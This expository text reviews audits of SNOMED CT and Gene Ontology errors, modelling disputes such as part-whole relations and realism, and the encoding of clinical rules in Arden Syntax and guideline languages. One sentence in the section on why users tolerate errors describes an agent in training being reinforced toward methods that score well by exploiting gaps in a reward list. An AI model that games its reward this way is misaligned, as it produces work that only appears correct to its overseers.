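Wei and Bodenreider distinguish logical errors, which a classifier can detect, from content errors, which it can't. SNOMED CT's editors remove the logical errors before each release, so the errors that reach users are content errors. Finding those takes someone with medical knowledge, such as that amputation is a kind of excision.

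Finding errors also takes a way to decide where the expert should look. The expert who found the specimen errors worked through small groups of concepts whose definitions used the same attributes. A duplicate or missing link is much easier to notice in such a group than in the whole July 2009 release that Wei and Bodenreider studied, which had 289,000 concepts.

### What the audits found

Most later auditors have used programs to choose what experts look at. In *Mining non-lattice subgraphs for detecting missing hierarchical relations and concepts* (2017), Cui, Zhu and colleagues searched the September 2015 US edition of SNOMED CT for pairs of concepts with two closest common ancestors, neither above the other. In a tidy hierarchy a pair has only one, so a second suggests that a link may be missing.

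For example, "Irritable bowel syndrome with diarrhea" and a childhood variant of the syndrome both came under "Irritable bowel syndrome" and, separately, under "Disorder of colon". The syndrome affects the colon, so "Irritable bowel syndrome" should have come under "Disorder of colon". Adding that link leaves the two concepts with a single closest shared ancestor.

The program found 171,011 fragments with this kind of shape, too many for anyone to review, so it also compared the words in the concepts' names. "Chronic duodenal ulcer with perforation AND obstruction" contains every word of "Duodenal ulcer with perforation AND obstruction", which suggests that the first is a kind of the second. The researchers had to exclude names with words such as "not" and "without" from this test. Otherwise a concept for anaemia in pregnancy with the baby "not yet delivered" would have looked like a kind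 of anaemia with the baby "delivered".

Filtering by word patterns left 6,801 fragments, of which 2,046 contained only four to six concepts. Of these small fragments, 1,300 covered findings and procedures, and the researchers sampled 100 of them at random. One researcher then removed the most complicated cases and those that SNOMED CT's editors were unlikely to act on, leaving 59. Two clinical experts reviewed the 59 and found an error in every one.

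That result shows that the program is good at finding errors, but not how common errors are, because the 59 fragments had an unusual shape and suspicious names, and had also passed a colleague's inspection. Both experts were also co-authors of the paper. In six cases they agreed that something was wrong but rejected the proposed repair because it didn't address the underlying problem. The other 53 fragments needed 61 corrections, which added 59 missing is-a relations and two missing concepts.

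The same research group and its collaborators have published several audits of this kind. Hao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Quantitatively assessing the impact of the quality of SNOMED CT subtype hierarchy*, bring together six of them:

| US edition audited | How the program chose candidates | Missing is-a relations that experts confirmed |
|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | Shape of the hierarchy and word patterns | 59 |
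| September 2017 | Shape of the hierarchy and expanded names | 185 |
| September 2017 | Words and noun phrases in names | 90 |
| September 2019 | Replacing a phrase in a name with a more general one | 173 |
| September 2019 | Deep learning on names, hierarchy and definitions | 216 |
| March 2022 | Replacing part of a name, guided by existing is-a relations | 89 |

The numbers in the last column depend mostly on how many candidates the experts had time to check. In the March 2022 audit, the program proposed 3,228 missing relations, and one doctor reviewed a random sample of 100 and confirmed 89. If the sample was typical and the doctor was right, that edition should have included about 2,900 of the proposed relations, give or take roughly 200. This is less than one for every hundred concepts, but it counts only the errors that one method could detect. The program probably would not have proposed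 a link between concepts whose names share no words.

Confirmation rates have varied. *Auditing SNOMED CT Hierarchical Relations Based on Lexical Features of Concepts* (Cui, Bodenreider and colleagues, 2018) reports that two experts confirmed 185 of 223 suggestions, or 83%, in the first of the two September 2017 audits. The rate was much lower in *Enhancing the Quality of Hierarchic Relations in the National Cancer Institute Thesaurus*, which applied a similar method to a cancer vocabulary. The experts who maintain that vocabulary accepted only 72 of the 176 suggestions they reviewed, or 41%. The vocabulary and the candidates were also different, so the choice of judges may not explain the gap, but 89% shouldn't be taken as the share that SNOMED CT's own editors would accept.

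Editors have corrected many of these errors. Of the 812 relations in the table, 368 were in place by September 2023. For example, an audit of the September 2019 edition found that SNOMED CT did not class phlebitis of the anterior tibial vein as phlebitis of the tibial vein, and it now does. But a separate audit found 67 wrong links in the March 2022 edition, and 48 of them were still there eighteen months later. Nobody recorded whether the editors were responding to the audits, so some of the corrections may have been by-products of other editing.

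### A search for arthritis of the knee

A missing link matters most when someone searches for a group of patients. Hao and colleagues measured the effect using records from more than 700 American hospitals and 7,000 clinics. The records contained 567 million diagnoses of all kinds for about 7 million people who had been diagnosed with or tested for COVID-19, or who had another acute respiratory illness. Many of the diagnoses used ICD billing codes, so the researchers first mapped them to SNOMED CT.

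In the September 2023 US edition, "Osteoarthritis of knee" did not come under "Arthritis of knee". A search for arthritis of the knee, including everything below it in the hierarchy, found 47,552 patients. With the link in place, it would have found 660,907. The share of the right patients that a search finds is its recall:

recall = 47,552 / 660,907 ≈ 0.07

The search therefore missed 93% of the patients, more than 600,000 people. An epidemiologist who used it without checking could have concluded that arthritis of the knee was rare, or studied only its less common forms.

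The damage was much smaller higher up. A search for a more general concept, such as joint disorders, may reach the osteoarthritis patients by another path, or may cover so many people that their absence makes less difference. Hao and colleagues therefore also averaged the recall over the parent concept and all its ancestors, in two ways. If *N*(*p*) is the set of patients found by searching for concept *p*, and *M* is the set of patients with the misplaced concept, then:

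macro-averaged recall = the mean, over every *p*, of |*N*(*p*)| / |*M* ∪ *N*(*p*)|

micro-averaged recall = the sum of |*N*(*p*)| over every *p*, divided by the sum of |*M* ∪ *N*(*p*)|

The vertical bars mean "the number of patients in", and ∪ combines two sets without counting anyone twice. The macro average weights every concept equally, while the micro average gives more weight to concepts with many patients, which tend to be the general ones. For the knee, the macro average is 0.87 and the micro average is 0.97.

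The effect of a missing link varies enormously. These are five of the ten examples in the paper:

| Misplaced concept | Concept searched for | Patients found | Patients with the link in place | Recall | Macro average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abrasion of pelvic region | Superficial injury of pelvic region | 4 | 4,616 | 0.1% | 94% |
| Osteoarthritis of knee | Arthritis of knee | 47,552 | 660,907 | 7% | 87% |
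| Gastric ulcer without hemorrhage AND without perforation | Peptic ulcer without hemorrhage AND without perforation | 24,122 | 100,349 | 24% | 95% |
| Cognitive communication disorder | Cognitive disorder | 27,482 | 42,301 | 65% | 98% |
| Inflammatory carcinoma of breast | Inflammatory disorder of breast | 60,238 | 60,272 | 99.9% | 99.99% |

The last row also shows that an expert's confirmation can be disputed. Inflammatory breast cancer is named for the red, swollen skin that results when cancer cells block the lymph vessels. A doctor could reasonably argue that the cancer isn't an inflammatory disorder and that SNOMED CT was right to leave the link out. Some doctors would make a similar argument about osteoarthritis, which they consider a disease of wear. But a researcher who expected a search for arthritis to include osteoarthritis would still get the wrong patients.

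Wrong links instead bring in patients who don't belong. SNOMED CT classed "Toxic encephalopathy", a brain disorder caused by a poison, as a kind of "Toxic metabolic encephalopathy". The experts had also confirmed that the opposite link was missing, so an editor seems to have entered the relation backwards. A search for "Toxic metabolic encephalopathy" found 192,904 patients, but would have found only 153,319 without the wrong link. The search's precision, the share of its results that are correct, was 79%. Averaged over the ancestors, precision was above 98% by either method.

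Another link classed "Finding of thought content" as a kind of "Disturbance in content of thought", although such a finding can be normal. Without the link, only 8 of the 212,681 patients would have remained. That drop probably overstates the harm, since some of the other patients presumably had delusions or other real disturbances that SNOMED CT had classed only under the broader finding.

Hao and colleagues report that these losses were statistically significant, but they tested only whether typical recall was below 1. Recall can never be above 1, so with 407 missing links almost any loss, however small, would have been significant. The individual results are more informative. For 16 of the 48 wrong links, searches for the two concepts found no patients, so a third of those errors had no effect on searches of the records of 7 million people.

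Even a perfect hierarchy would not make every search right. Elkheder and colleagues, who rebuilt disease definitions for British records, warn that a researcher may not want everything that SNOMED CT puts under a concept. A study of diabetes, for instance, may or may not need to include diabetes in pregnancy. They also note that doctors sometimes record a cancer with a concept meant for laboratory reports on tissue, which is in a different part of the hierarchy from cancer diagnoses. Researchers therefore have to check the list of concepts before using it, and someone who knows the disease would probably notice that osteoarthritis was missing.

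### How many GO annotations are wrong?

Auditors of GO have concentrated on its annotations. In *Estimating the annotation error rate of curated GO database sequence annotations*, Jones, Brown and Baumann (2007) estimated the March 2006 error rate without rereading any papers, using the fact that proteins with similar sequences often have similar functions.

The researchers started with 59,251 proteins. For each one, a program searched the others for similar sequences, chose the one whose GO terms agreed best, and calculated what share of that protein's terms the first protein also had. This share averaged about 0.758. The researchers then deliberately corrupted between 2% and 40% of the terms and found that agreement fell by about 0.706 of a percentage point for every percentage point of added error.

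If adding errors lowers agreement at a steady rate, then removing the existing errors should raise it at the same rate. The remaining problem was to work out how well similar proteins would agree if the annotations had no errors at all, because some of them really do have different functions. Jones and colleagues made two estimates of this, 0.882 and 0.851, which give:

(0.882 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 18%

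(0.851 − 0.758) / 0.706 ≈ 13%

These figures are for annotations that curators made without using sequence similarity, mainly from published experiments and authors' statements. The same method gave an error rate of 49% for annotations that curators inferred from similar sequences. The combined estimate for all curated annotations was 28% to 30%.

The estimates depend heavily on how often annotations are assumed to match when there are no errors. The higher estimate assumes that any two proteins with one term in common would then match completely, and the lower one assumes that UniProt's annotations were perfect. The method also counts only exact matches as agreement, so a difference counted as an error even if one curator chose "nucleolus" and another the more general "nucleus", or if one protein's annotation was still incomplete. The 13% to 18% therefore includes a lot of vague and incomplete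 annotations as well as false ones.

In *Curation accuracy of model organism databases*, Keseler, Skrzypek and colleagues (2014) checked something simpler, whether the cited paper supports the recorded fact. Checkers from outside each database picked facts from randomly chosen gene pages in EcoCyc and a database on the yeast *Candida*, then compared them with the cited papers. They found errors in 10 of 633 facts, or 1.6%. Because the sample was small, the plausible error rate ranged from roughly 0.3% to 2.8% for EcoCyc and 0.4% to 3.6% for *Candida*. The facts included GO annotations and other information, such as which cofactor an enzyme needs.

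Some of the errors were in GO annotations. A curator had annotated the *E. coli* protein ArtQ as transporting amino acids across the cell membrane, but only the whole complex it belongs to could do that. In another case, one section of a paper described an enzyme's activity in two parts of the cell, and a different section identified the protein from one of those parts. The curator didn't connect the two sections and chose the wrong cellular component.

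Keseler and colleagues did not count facts that a curator had missed, or terms that were correct but too general, which probably explains much of the difference from the earlier estimate. Their 1.6% is the more useful figure for a biologist deciding whether to believe an experimental annotation, but it is far too low for one who needs the annotations to describe a protein completely. It also comes from two well-curated databases, and Karp, who leads EcoCyc, co-wrote the paper.

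There was a similar argument about protein interaction databases. According to *Curating the innate immunity interactome*, one group suggested an error rate close to 50%, while the databases' own recheck put it at 2% to 9%. The critics had apparently relied in part on how little the databases overlapped, but the teams running several of the databases had divided the papers among themselves to keep the overlap small.

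An annotation can also match its paper and still be false because the paper is wrong. Checking each fact against its source, as Keseler and colleagues did, would not detect this kind of error. *Expert curation in UniProtKB* (Poux, Magrane and colleagues, 2014) uses the enzyme sirtuin-5 to show how UniProt's curators record conflicting publications.

GO's curators have changed their methods since 2006. Much of the inference from related genes is now done through PAN-GO's reviewed family trees, so the 49% should not be applied to today's annotations. They have also corrected particular batches of annotations. *Exploring inconsistencies in genome-wide protein function annotations* used machine learning to find suspicious annotations. The original annotators traced the errors to a small part of one analysis from 2001 and 2002, and replied that they had corrected them.

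### Do two people record the same thing?

Two trained people often choose different entries for the same information, even when neither has made an obvious mistake. Andrews, Richesson and Krischer tested this for SNOMED CT in 2007 by sending 319 questions and answers from medical research forms to three professional coding companies. The companies showed little agreement about which concepts to use, even under a generous definition of agreement. Research forms are harder to code than a typical diagnosis, so doctors who pick "Appendicitis" from a list probably agree much more often.

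GO's curators seem to agree more about what is true than about what to include. In 2005, Camon and colleagues compared the work of EBI's curators and estimated that 91% to 100% of their annotations were correct, but that the curators captured as little as 72% of what the papers contained. Two accurate curators could therefore produce different lists of annotations from the same article.

Checking is easier than curating from scratch, but people disagree when checking too. The checkers in Keseler's study first reported 21 errors. On review, about half didn't count, either because the checker had missed the fact in the paper or because the fact was right but the citation was wrong.

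GO's omissions are also uneven. Curators can annotate only what laboratories publish, and laboratories publish far more about some genes than others. Haynes, Tomczak and Khatri argued in 2018 that the imbalance reinforces itself, because researchers choose well-annotated genes over genes with stronger molecular evidence, and their experiments then add more annotations to the same genes. A biologist who runs an enrichment analysis can therefore miss a process whose genes few people have studied, even if every annotation in GO is correct.

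### Why users put up with the errors

Most users of SNOMED CT and GO read the results before they act on them. A doctor who sees "Diabetes mellitus" in a patient's record treats diabetes, regardless of where the term sits in SNOMED CT's hierarchy. A biologist who finds that "DNA repair" is enriched in a list of genes will usually look at which genes they are, and may test one in the lab before building on the result.

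Most errors also affect few people at a time. If one of the six "DNA repair" annotations in the enrichment example were wrong, the probability of getting the result by chance would rise from about 1 in 2,000 to about 1 in 300. The biologist would probably still notice this weaker result. Errors do the most harm when they affect something common, as with the knee, or when one faulty rule or analysis produces many of them.

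Few users report the errors they encounter. In 2014, EcoCyc received about one report every two months and the *Candida* database one or two a year, although both invited corrections on their pages. If the true error rate is near 1.6%, users either don't notice most of the errors or work around them.

Researchers also have no reason to look for errors. A researcher gains nothing from SNOMED CT's omission of osteoarthritis from arthritis, so she finds out only if her study involves osteoarthritis. An agent in training, however, may try thousands of ways to do a task. If its reward depends on a list with similar gaps, training will reinforce any method that scores well because of a gap, so even a rare error can affect much of what the agent does.

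## What do modellers disagree about?

An auditor can call a link in an ontology wrong only if modellers agree on the right answer, and on some basic questions they don't. For example, whether inflammatory breast cancer is an inflammatory disorder depends partly on what the editors want "inflammatory disorder" to mean. Modellers have argued for longer about how a part relates to its whole, what an entry stands for, and what counts as a biological process.

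### Why losing a finger is not losing a hand

Doctors count an injury to a finger as an injury to the hand, but they don't count the amputation of a finger as an amputation of the hand, even though it is an operation on the hand. In *Representation of Part-Whole Relationships in SNOMED CT*, Seyed, Rector and colleagues point out that medical language usually leaves readers to infer this difference. "Heart disease" includes disease of a single valve, while the rarer word "pancarditis" means inflammation of the whole heart. A classifier works only from the definitions, so editors have to build the difference into them.

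SNOMED CT's method is to have three concepts for a body part, known as an SEP triple (structure, entire, part):

| Concept | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Hand structure | A whole hand or any part of one |
| Entire hand | A whole hand only |
| Hand part | Any part of a hand, but not a whole one |

The finger's triple comes under the hand's, and the hand's under the upper limb's:

Entire finger ⊑ Finger structure ⊑ Hand part ⊑ Hand structure ⊑ Upper limb part ⊑ Upper limb structure

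For an injury, the editor picks the "structure" concept as the site. "Finger structure" is a kind of "Hand structure", so the classifier files finger injuries under hand injuries, just as it filed appendicitis under inflammation of the intestine. For an amputation, the editor picks the "entire" concept. "Entire finger" is not a kind of "Entire hand", so finger amputations are not filed under hand amputations. But "Entire finger" is a kind of "Hand structure", so finger amputations still count as operations on the hand. The classifier places all of these correctly using only is-a relations.

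The method fails if the editor picks the wrong concept from the triple. If "Amputation of upper limb" had the site "Upper limb structure", every finger amputation would meet its definition, and a search for patients who had lost an arm would also return those who had lost a finger. The mistake is easy to make because the structure concept is right for most disorders and operations, and because everyday names refer to it. Under SNOMED International's *Naming Convention for SEP Model*, "Thumb" is a synonym of "Thumb structure", and every name for the whole thumb must include the word "entire".

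The triples are also irregular. When SNOMED RT and CTV3 each had a concept with the same name, the merger turned the SNOMED RT concept into the structure concept and the CTV3 concept into the entire concept. Editors missed some of these pairs, and some structure concepts still have no entire concept below them. Elsewhere, editors departed from strict anatomy to get the classification they wanted. For example, they placed perirenal tissue, which surrounds the kidney but isn't part of it, under "Kidney structure" so that a perirenal abscess would count as a renal abscess. SNOMED International now concedes that this policy introduced "undesirable variation and arbitrariness" and intends to phase it out.

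Stefan Schulz, a medical informatics researcher, helped devise SEP triples in 1998 for description logics that could not express that a part of a part is a part of the whole. About ten years later, he was among those trying to replace them. Baader, Schulz and colleagues, in *How should parthood relations be expressed in SNOMED CT?*, proposed one concept per body part, an explicit part-of relation, and two location relations. The first, has-location, follows this rule:

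has-location ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ has-location

The sign ∘ means "followed by", and a proper part is any part except the whole itself. If an injury is located in a finger, and the finger is a proper part of a hand, then the injury is also located in the hand. The second relation, has-exact-location, has no such rule, so if an amputation's exact location is a finger, it doesn't follow that its exact location is the hand. But exact location implies location, so the amputation is still an operation on the hand.

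These rules need an extended version of EL, but a program can still classify an ontology written in it in polynomial time. Classification got faster in the group's experiments because the new model didn't need two extra concepts for every body part.

Compatibility with existing content was harder. Other definitions already used the structure and part concepts, so the new model had to reproduce them. Defining "Hand structure" as anything that is part of a hand, and "Hand part" as anything that is a proper part of one, seems to do this. But the classifier could then no longer derive that every finger structure is a hand part. To restore that link, the group needed another rule:

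part-of ∘ proper-part-of ⊑ proper-part-of

Since every proper part is also a part, each relation now depended on the other. OWL 2, the current version of OWL, forbids such circular rules. The group's own classifier could process them, but standard OWL 2 programs would have rejected the file.

Seyed and colleagues compared four replacements for the triples and did not necessarily advise against keeping them. Users found the triples cumbersome to browse, but better labels could fix that. One replacement, which defined "Heart structure" as a heart or a part of one, was the slowest to classify in early tests because of the "or". The main argument for an explicit part-of relation is that editors could state things the triples can't express, such as that if a finger is on the left, so is the hand it belongs to.

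SNOMED CT has worked around this dispute. According to the January 2026 editorial guide, it still uses SEP triples, and the classifier ignores the part-of relationships that SNOMED International distributes alongside them. The editors have yet to review and approve a fuller draft set of these relationships. SNOMED International argues that the triples already produce the is-a relations it needs, and that using part-of in definitions would require significant changes to the model. In July 2026, the editors were still updating and validating the list of which concept plays which role in a triple. Hospitals have used SNOMED CT throughout, though the misplaced foot arteries show that the workaround can cause errors.

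### Does an entry stand for a thing or an idea?

SNOMED CT calls its entries concepts. Barry Smith, a philosopher at the University at Buffalo, and Werner Ceusters, who works on medical informatics there, think this is a mistake. They argue that an entry should name a kind of thing that exists in reality, such as appendicitis, rather than an idea that clinicians share. Their position is called ontological realism.

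Their best argument is that editors can check entries against reality. One harmless bacterium, for example, disproves the claim that every bacterium is an infectious agent. If the entries stood only for ideas, an editor could reply that doctors do think of bacteria as infectious agents, and the dispute would be hard to settle.

Realists particularly object to entries that mix facts about the patient with facts about what somebody knows. Schulz and colleagues gave the example of "Newly diagnosed diabetes", which is not a different type of diabetes just because a doctor has recently found it. They also noted that nobody had settled whether an instance of "Chest pain" is the pain in a patient's chest or the entry in the patient's record.

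The definition of "Biopsy planned" refers to a biopsy, and in a description logic that means a biopsy exists. A program that took the definition literally could count a biopsy the patient later refused.

Cimino, whose list of requirements for vocabularies included building them from concepts, argued in a 2006 reply to Smith that concepts and kinds in reality can coexist in one terminology, and that what a terminology should contain depends on what it is for. The strongest support for his view is what doctors have to record. A pathologist who can't tell whether a growth is malignant needs the term "Neoplasm, uncertain whether benign or malignant", because the next doctor will act on that uncertainty. "Non-A-non-B hepatitis" described what doctors had ruled out, but in 1980 it was the most accurate term they could record.

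In 2010 Gary Merrill argued that realist philosophy adds little to the practical method that Smith and Ceusters recommend. A modeller can write clear definitions and keep is-a separate from part-of without deciding whether kinds exist independently of people's minds. Smith and Ceusters answered that Merrill had found no errors in their work and had criticized views about kinds that they did not hold.

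Two audits from this period tested SNOMED CT against ontological principles, and they help in judging Merrill's claim. Bodenreider, Smith and colleagues (2007), in *Investigating subsumption in SNOMED CT*, wrote as realists and called the entries classes, not concepts. They checked all 269,864 current entries in the January 2004 release against seven principles:

| Principle | Result |
|---|---|
| Every entry has a parent | Met, apart from the root |
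| Each hierarchy has a single root | Met |
| An entry with children has at least two | 31% of entries with children had only one |
| An entry has only one parent | 28% had several |
| A child's description differs from its parent's | 51% of parent–child pairs showed no difference |
| A child keeps or refines all its parent's attributes | 7,226 exceptions |
| A child differs from its parent in exactly one way | Of the pairs that differed at all, 44% differed in several ways |

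Many of these failures are not errors. The 51% includes the branches that have no attributes, such as organisms. The figure was 23% among procedures and 14% among specimens. The one-parent principle is controversial, and the flatfoot operation breaks it for a good reason, since both of its parents are useful. Bodenreider and colleagues presented the failures as places for editors to check, and acknowledged that meeting all seven principles would not prove an ontology sound.

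Looking in those places turned up real mistakes. In SNOMED CT, "Congenital absence of liver" had only one child, "Congenital absence of lobe of liver". The parent also had "Congenital absence of liver, total" as a synonym, so a baby born without one lobe counted as having no liver.

Another of their examples is less convincing. They thought "Closed fracture of skull" and "Closed fracture of skull without intracranial injury" differed only in what the doctor knows. But whether the brain is injured is a fact about the patient, and it greatly affects treatment.

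The other audit, by Héja and colleagues, compared the January 2006 release with DOLCE, a general-purpose ontology of broad categories such as objects, events and roles. They chose concepts that were likely to be wrong, so their results give no error rate. They found that the release placed "Smoker", a person, under a finding about smoking behaviour. It classified haemin as a kind of haemoglobin, though haemin is only a constituent of it, and an exacerbation of an asthma attack as a kind of asthma instead of a stage of it. It also placed "Alcoholic beverage" under "Central depressant", although the drink only contains a substance that acts as one.

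How much this matters depends on the use. A poisons researcher might be glad that a search for depressants includes alcoholic drinks. Héja's group wanted programs to reason from the definitions to check and connect the disease and procedure classifications used in Hungary, and they ruled out using SNOMED CT as a loosely structured list for this. They could either rebuild it on sounder principles or build a new ontology and map SNOMED CT to it. They suspected that the errors arose because SNOMED CT's developers had put clinicians' need to find concepts easily ahead of formal rigour.

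The two audits partly support Merrill. DOLCE's designers wanted to describe how people use concepts, which is close to the view that realists reject. Yet an audit based on DOLCE produced much the same complaints as the realists' own. Most of the benefit of an audit seems to come from checking the hierarchy against explicit rules, whatever philosophy the auditor holds.

Nobody has settled this dispute. SNOMED CT still calls its entries concepts, but its guide to anatomy uses realist language. In the guide, "Entire heart" covers all individual hearts, and the entire concept is the one that represents the real anatomical entity. In *Axiomatizing SNOMED CT Disorders*, Ceusters and Pengput describe SNOMED CT as a concept-based terminology for structured clinical reporting, and contrast it with the Basic Formal Ontology, which is built on types claimed to exist in reality. If the two have different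 purposes, they don't need the same answer. Doctors can keep recording chest pain in the meantime, because whether the code stands for the pain or the record entry doesn't change which patients get it.

### What counts as a biological process?

GO's founders described a biological process loosely in 2000, as a biological objective to which a gene product contributes. *The Gene Ontology knowledgebase in 2026* defines it more narrowly, as "the execution of a genetically encoded biological module or program", made up of all the steps needed to reach a specific objective. Many of the terms editors have withdrawn in recent years didn't fit the current definition.

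One group described the effects of experiments. Suppose researchers delete a gene and more cells burst and die. A curator could once have annotated the gene with "negative regulation of necrotic cell death". But the gene's normal function might be to maintain the cell membrane. Cells die without the gene, but that doesn't mean they contain a program for preventing this kind of death.

Such terms have the advantage of staying close to the evidence. The researchers saw cells die, but identifying the program behind the deaths requires interpretation. A biologist may also want a list of all the genes whose loss has this effect. However, several organism databases record the effects of mutations separately, so the observation would still be available if GO dropped the term.

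The new definition still allows some kinds of disturbance. GO has a branch for the ways microbes interfere with their hosts and another for the effects of venom. A bacterium that blocks an immune response is carrying out something its own genes encode, unlike a scientist who deletes a gene.

The other group of terms duplicated molecular functions. Earlier versions of GO treated almost any chemical conversion in a cell as a metabolic process. Editors now use that label only for pathways that build molecules or break them down, so they withdrew the term "DNA methylation on cytosine" (the attachment of a small chemical group to one of DNA's four bases) and kept only the function term, "DNA (cytosine-5-)-methyltransferase activity".

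Because of the duplicates, an enzyme that methylates DNA could get two annotations for the same fact, which added to the near-identical results that users of enrichment analysis complain about. The duplicates also fit badly in GO's causal models, which build processes out of molecular functions. The consortium credits those models with turning a loose idea of gene function into a formal one and making annotations more consistent.

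But a process term can include proteins that a function term leaves out. DNMT3L, for example, can't methylate DNA itself but helps the enzymes that do, so it could be "involved in" DNA methylation without having methyltransferase activity. Curators can still give such a protein a term for the larger process, such as packing DNA tightly, but only if they know which process it serves. An experiment that measures only methylation may not show that.

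Within GO, this dispute is settled in principle, because the editors had the authority to choose a definition and apply it. They have not finished applying it, and have only started to overhaul the metabolic branch. Biologists had already used GO for years with a looser definition, and now have to expect results to change most in the branches that the editors have rebuilt.

### How much agreement a shared vocabulary needs

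People can share a vocabulary without agreeing on what its entries are. Two hospitals need to give code 74400008 to the same kinds of patients, and they can do so even if one's informatics staff are realists and the other's are not. Disagreement about how to code particular cases causes more problems. When three coding companies chose different SNOMED CT concepts for the same research questions, a search for any one concept would have missed some of the matching answers, even if the companies had agreed on what a concept is.

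Programs that draw conclusions on their own need more agreement than people do, but a convention can often provide it. Editors have to use "Finger structure" for injuries and not for amputations, but they don't have to believe that it names a real kind of thing. If two conventions can't coexist, as with GO's overlapping process and function terms, somebody needs the authority to choose one, and curators have to redo the affected annotations.

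SNOMED CT and GO may make this look easier than it is, because a vocabulary that failed over such a dispute would not be around to study. "Usable" has also mostly meant usable by people who read the results. Héja's group, which wanted programs to do the reasoning, judged SNOMED CT unfit for that purpose without major repairs.

An agent working on a computer faces a problem with files and folders similar to the one SNOMED CT faces with fingers and hands. Changing a file changes the folder it is in, but deleting the file does not delete the folder. Whoever writes a task specification can settle this once for all users with a convention like SNOMED CT's. But the meaning of "clear out this folder" depends on the user, as the meaning of "a tidy inbox" does, so no convention can settle it.

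## Has hand-encoding worked for medical procedures as it has for medical terms?

Hand-encoding has worked only in part for medical procedures. Hospitals use many hand-written rules about what doctors should do, and checks for drug interactions are almost universal. But no shared library of procedures has spread as widely as SNOMED CT, and doctors dismiss most of the warnings from interaction checks.

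A lack of expertise probably doesn't explain the difference. Columbia University, where Cimino wrote his requirements for vocabularies, was also the first site to run rules in Arden Syntax, the best-known language for writing them.

The rules often start from a clinical guideline, in which a specialist body advises doctors on how to manage a condition. A computer-interpretable guideline is a version that a program can apply to a patient's record.

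### A rule in Arden Syntax

A rule in Arden Syntax is called a Medical Logic Module. HL7, the health data standards organization that maintains the language, intended clinicians with little or no programming training to write the modules. According to HL7's *Arden FAQ*, each module contains enough knowledge to make a single decision.

The module below is adapted from a sample in *Arden Syntax and GELLO*, a guide by the software company noze. It warns a doctor whose patient is taking both a potassium supplement and a diuretic that makes the body retain potassium, because too much potassium can stop the heart. The adapted version omits the title, author and version headings.

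```
data:
  new_order  := event {drug order stored};
  diuretic   := read last {active potassium-sparing diuretic};
  supplement := read last {active potassium supplement};
;;
evoke:
  new_order;;
logic:
  if diuretic is present and supplement is present then
    conclude true;
  endif;
;;
action:
  write "Two drugs that raise potassium. Check blood level.";
;;
```

The evoke slot holds the trigger, so this module runs whenever someone orders a drug. The data slot fetches facts from the patient's record and gives each one a name. The logic slot tests whether both drugs are present. If they are, "conclude true" starts the action slot, which displays the warning.

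### The curly braces problem

The logic of this module could be the same in every hospital, but the parts in curly braces could not. Arden's designers used braces to mark everything that depends on a hospital's own systems, and the words inside them here only describe what a local programmer has to supply. One hospital might replace the description of the diuretic with a query like this:

`{SELECT drug FROM orders WHERE class = 'K-sparing' AND end_date IS NULL}`

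Another hospital's database will have different tables and columns, so its programmer has to write a different query. HL7's *Arden Syntax 2.10 draft* (2014) also allows braces in the statements that define events, messages and destinations. A hospital that imports a module may therefore have to redefine what triggers it and who gets the warning.

Some of this rewriting takes medical judgement. If a programmer treats a drug as active until its order has an end date, the module will warn about a supplement the patient stopped taking months ago. If the programmer counts only drugs dispensed in the past month, the module will miss a patient who is still using a three-month supply. Two hospitals could therefore get different warnings from identical logic.

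SNOMED CT can provide a shared code for each drug, but a program can't determine from that code where a hospital stores its orders or whether the patient still takes the drug. HL7 points out that this problem affects every language for clinical rules and that solving it would take standardization across the industry.

Rules can be hard to move even within one organization. *A study of diverse clinical decision support rule authoring environments* describes a health system with 2,300 medication rules written for its outpatient records. Its other sites could probably have used them too, but staff would have had to copy them by hand because each record system had its own dictionary and its own program for running rules.

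HL7 now has a standard format for health data, FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), which lets a rule request a patient's drugs the same way everywhere. However, Medexter, which sells Arden software, still reported in *AMIA 2022 Annual Symposium, Washington, D.C* that moving a module required changes at each site, and proposed FHIR as the remedy.

A common format doesn't remove all the local work. *An interoperable and reusable research environment for digital medicine* describes a library that translates between FHIR and another health data standard. Any project can reuse 365 (67%) of its 542 mappings, and the rest serve particular studies or sites. The library is for research data, so the share could differ for alerts.

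### Plans, timing and intentions

An Arden module makes one decision, but treatment usually takes many decisions over months. From the 1990s, several groups therefore designed languages for whole plans of care:

- **GLIF** (the Guideline Interchange Format) represents a guideline as a flowchart of decisions and actions, in which one step can contain another flowchart.
- **PROforma** builds plans from decisions, actions and requests for information. An author can list arguments for and against each option in a decision.
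- **Asbru** adds detailed timing, such as the earliest and latest time a treatment may start. It also lets an author state the intention behind a plan separately from its steps.

Stating a guideline's intentions helps when a doctor has good reason to depart from its steps. If the intention is to keep blood pressure below a certain level, a program can recognize that a doctor who achieved this with a different drug still served the guideline's purpose. But someone has to write the intention down, and the guideline may not state it precisely.

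*Comparing Computer-interpretable Guideline Models* (Peleg, Tu and colleagues, 2003) compared six of these languages by encoding real guidelines in them. All six could represent a guideline as a network of tasks carried out over time, though they differed in the details. The languages were therefore expressive enough to be useful, but hospitals rarely adopted them. In 2016, *Developing a modular architecture for creation of rule-based clinical diagnostic criteria* still described the use of computerized guidelines in practice as very limited.

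Arden did reach commercial products. HL7 listed four vendors that supported it in 2013, and the Australian Digital Health Agency's *Health Level Seven Arden Syntax for Medical Logic Systems* still lists it as an active standard. But hospitals also write rules with the tools built into their record systems, and those rules are harder to move to another vendor's system.

Much of the newer work uses Clinical Quality Language (CQL), an HL7 standard for writing clinical logic that often runs on FHIR data. American health programmes use it to define electronic quality measures, which calculate how often doctors give recommended care. The World Health Organization's SMART Guidelines, launched in 2021, use CQL and FHIR in one of several layers between a written guideline and working software. An earlier layer sets out the data and decision tables in a form health workers can read, so a country's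 medical staff can see and change choices that programmers might otherwise make alone.

Researchers are still working on encoding clinical guidelines. *Automation of Living Clinical Practice Guideline Development*, a review published in October 2026, found 26 studies on the topic, from early flowcharts to recent work with FHIR. This count doesn't show how many hospitals use the results.

### From a guideline sentence to exact conditions

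The 2017 American College of Cardiology and American Heart Association guideline on blood pressure describes an ACE inhibitor, a common blood pressure drug, as reasonable for most adults with both high blood pressure and chronic kidney disease (CKD). It says an ARB, a related type of drug, may be reasonable "if an ACE inhibitor is not tolerated".

A doctor can follow this advice without further explanation, but a program needs exact conditions. Samal, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, studied a set of alerts that encoded very similar advice for 15 primary care clinics. For patients taking neither type of drug, the logic was roughly:

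CKD ∧ pressure today > 140 ∧ earlier pressure > 140 ∧ no recorded ACE allergy → lisinopril 5 mg

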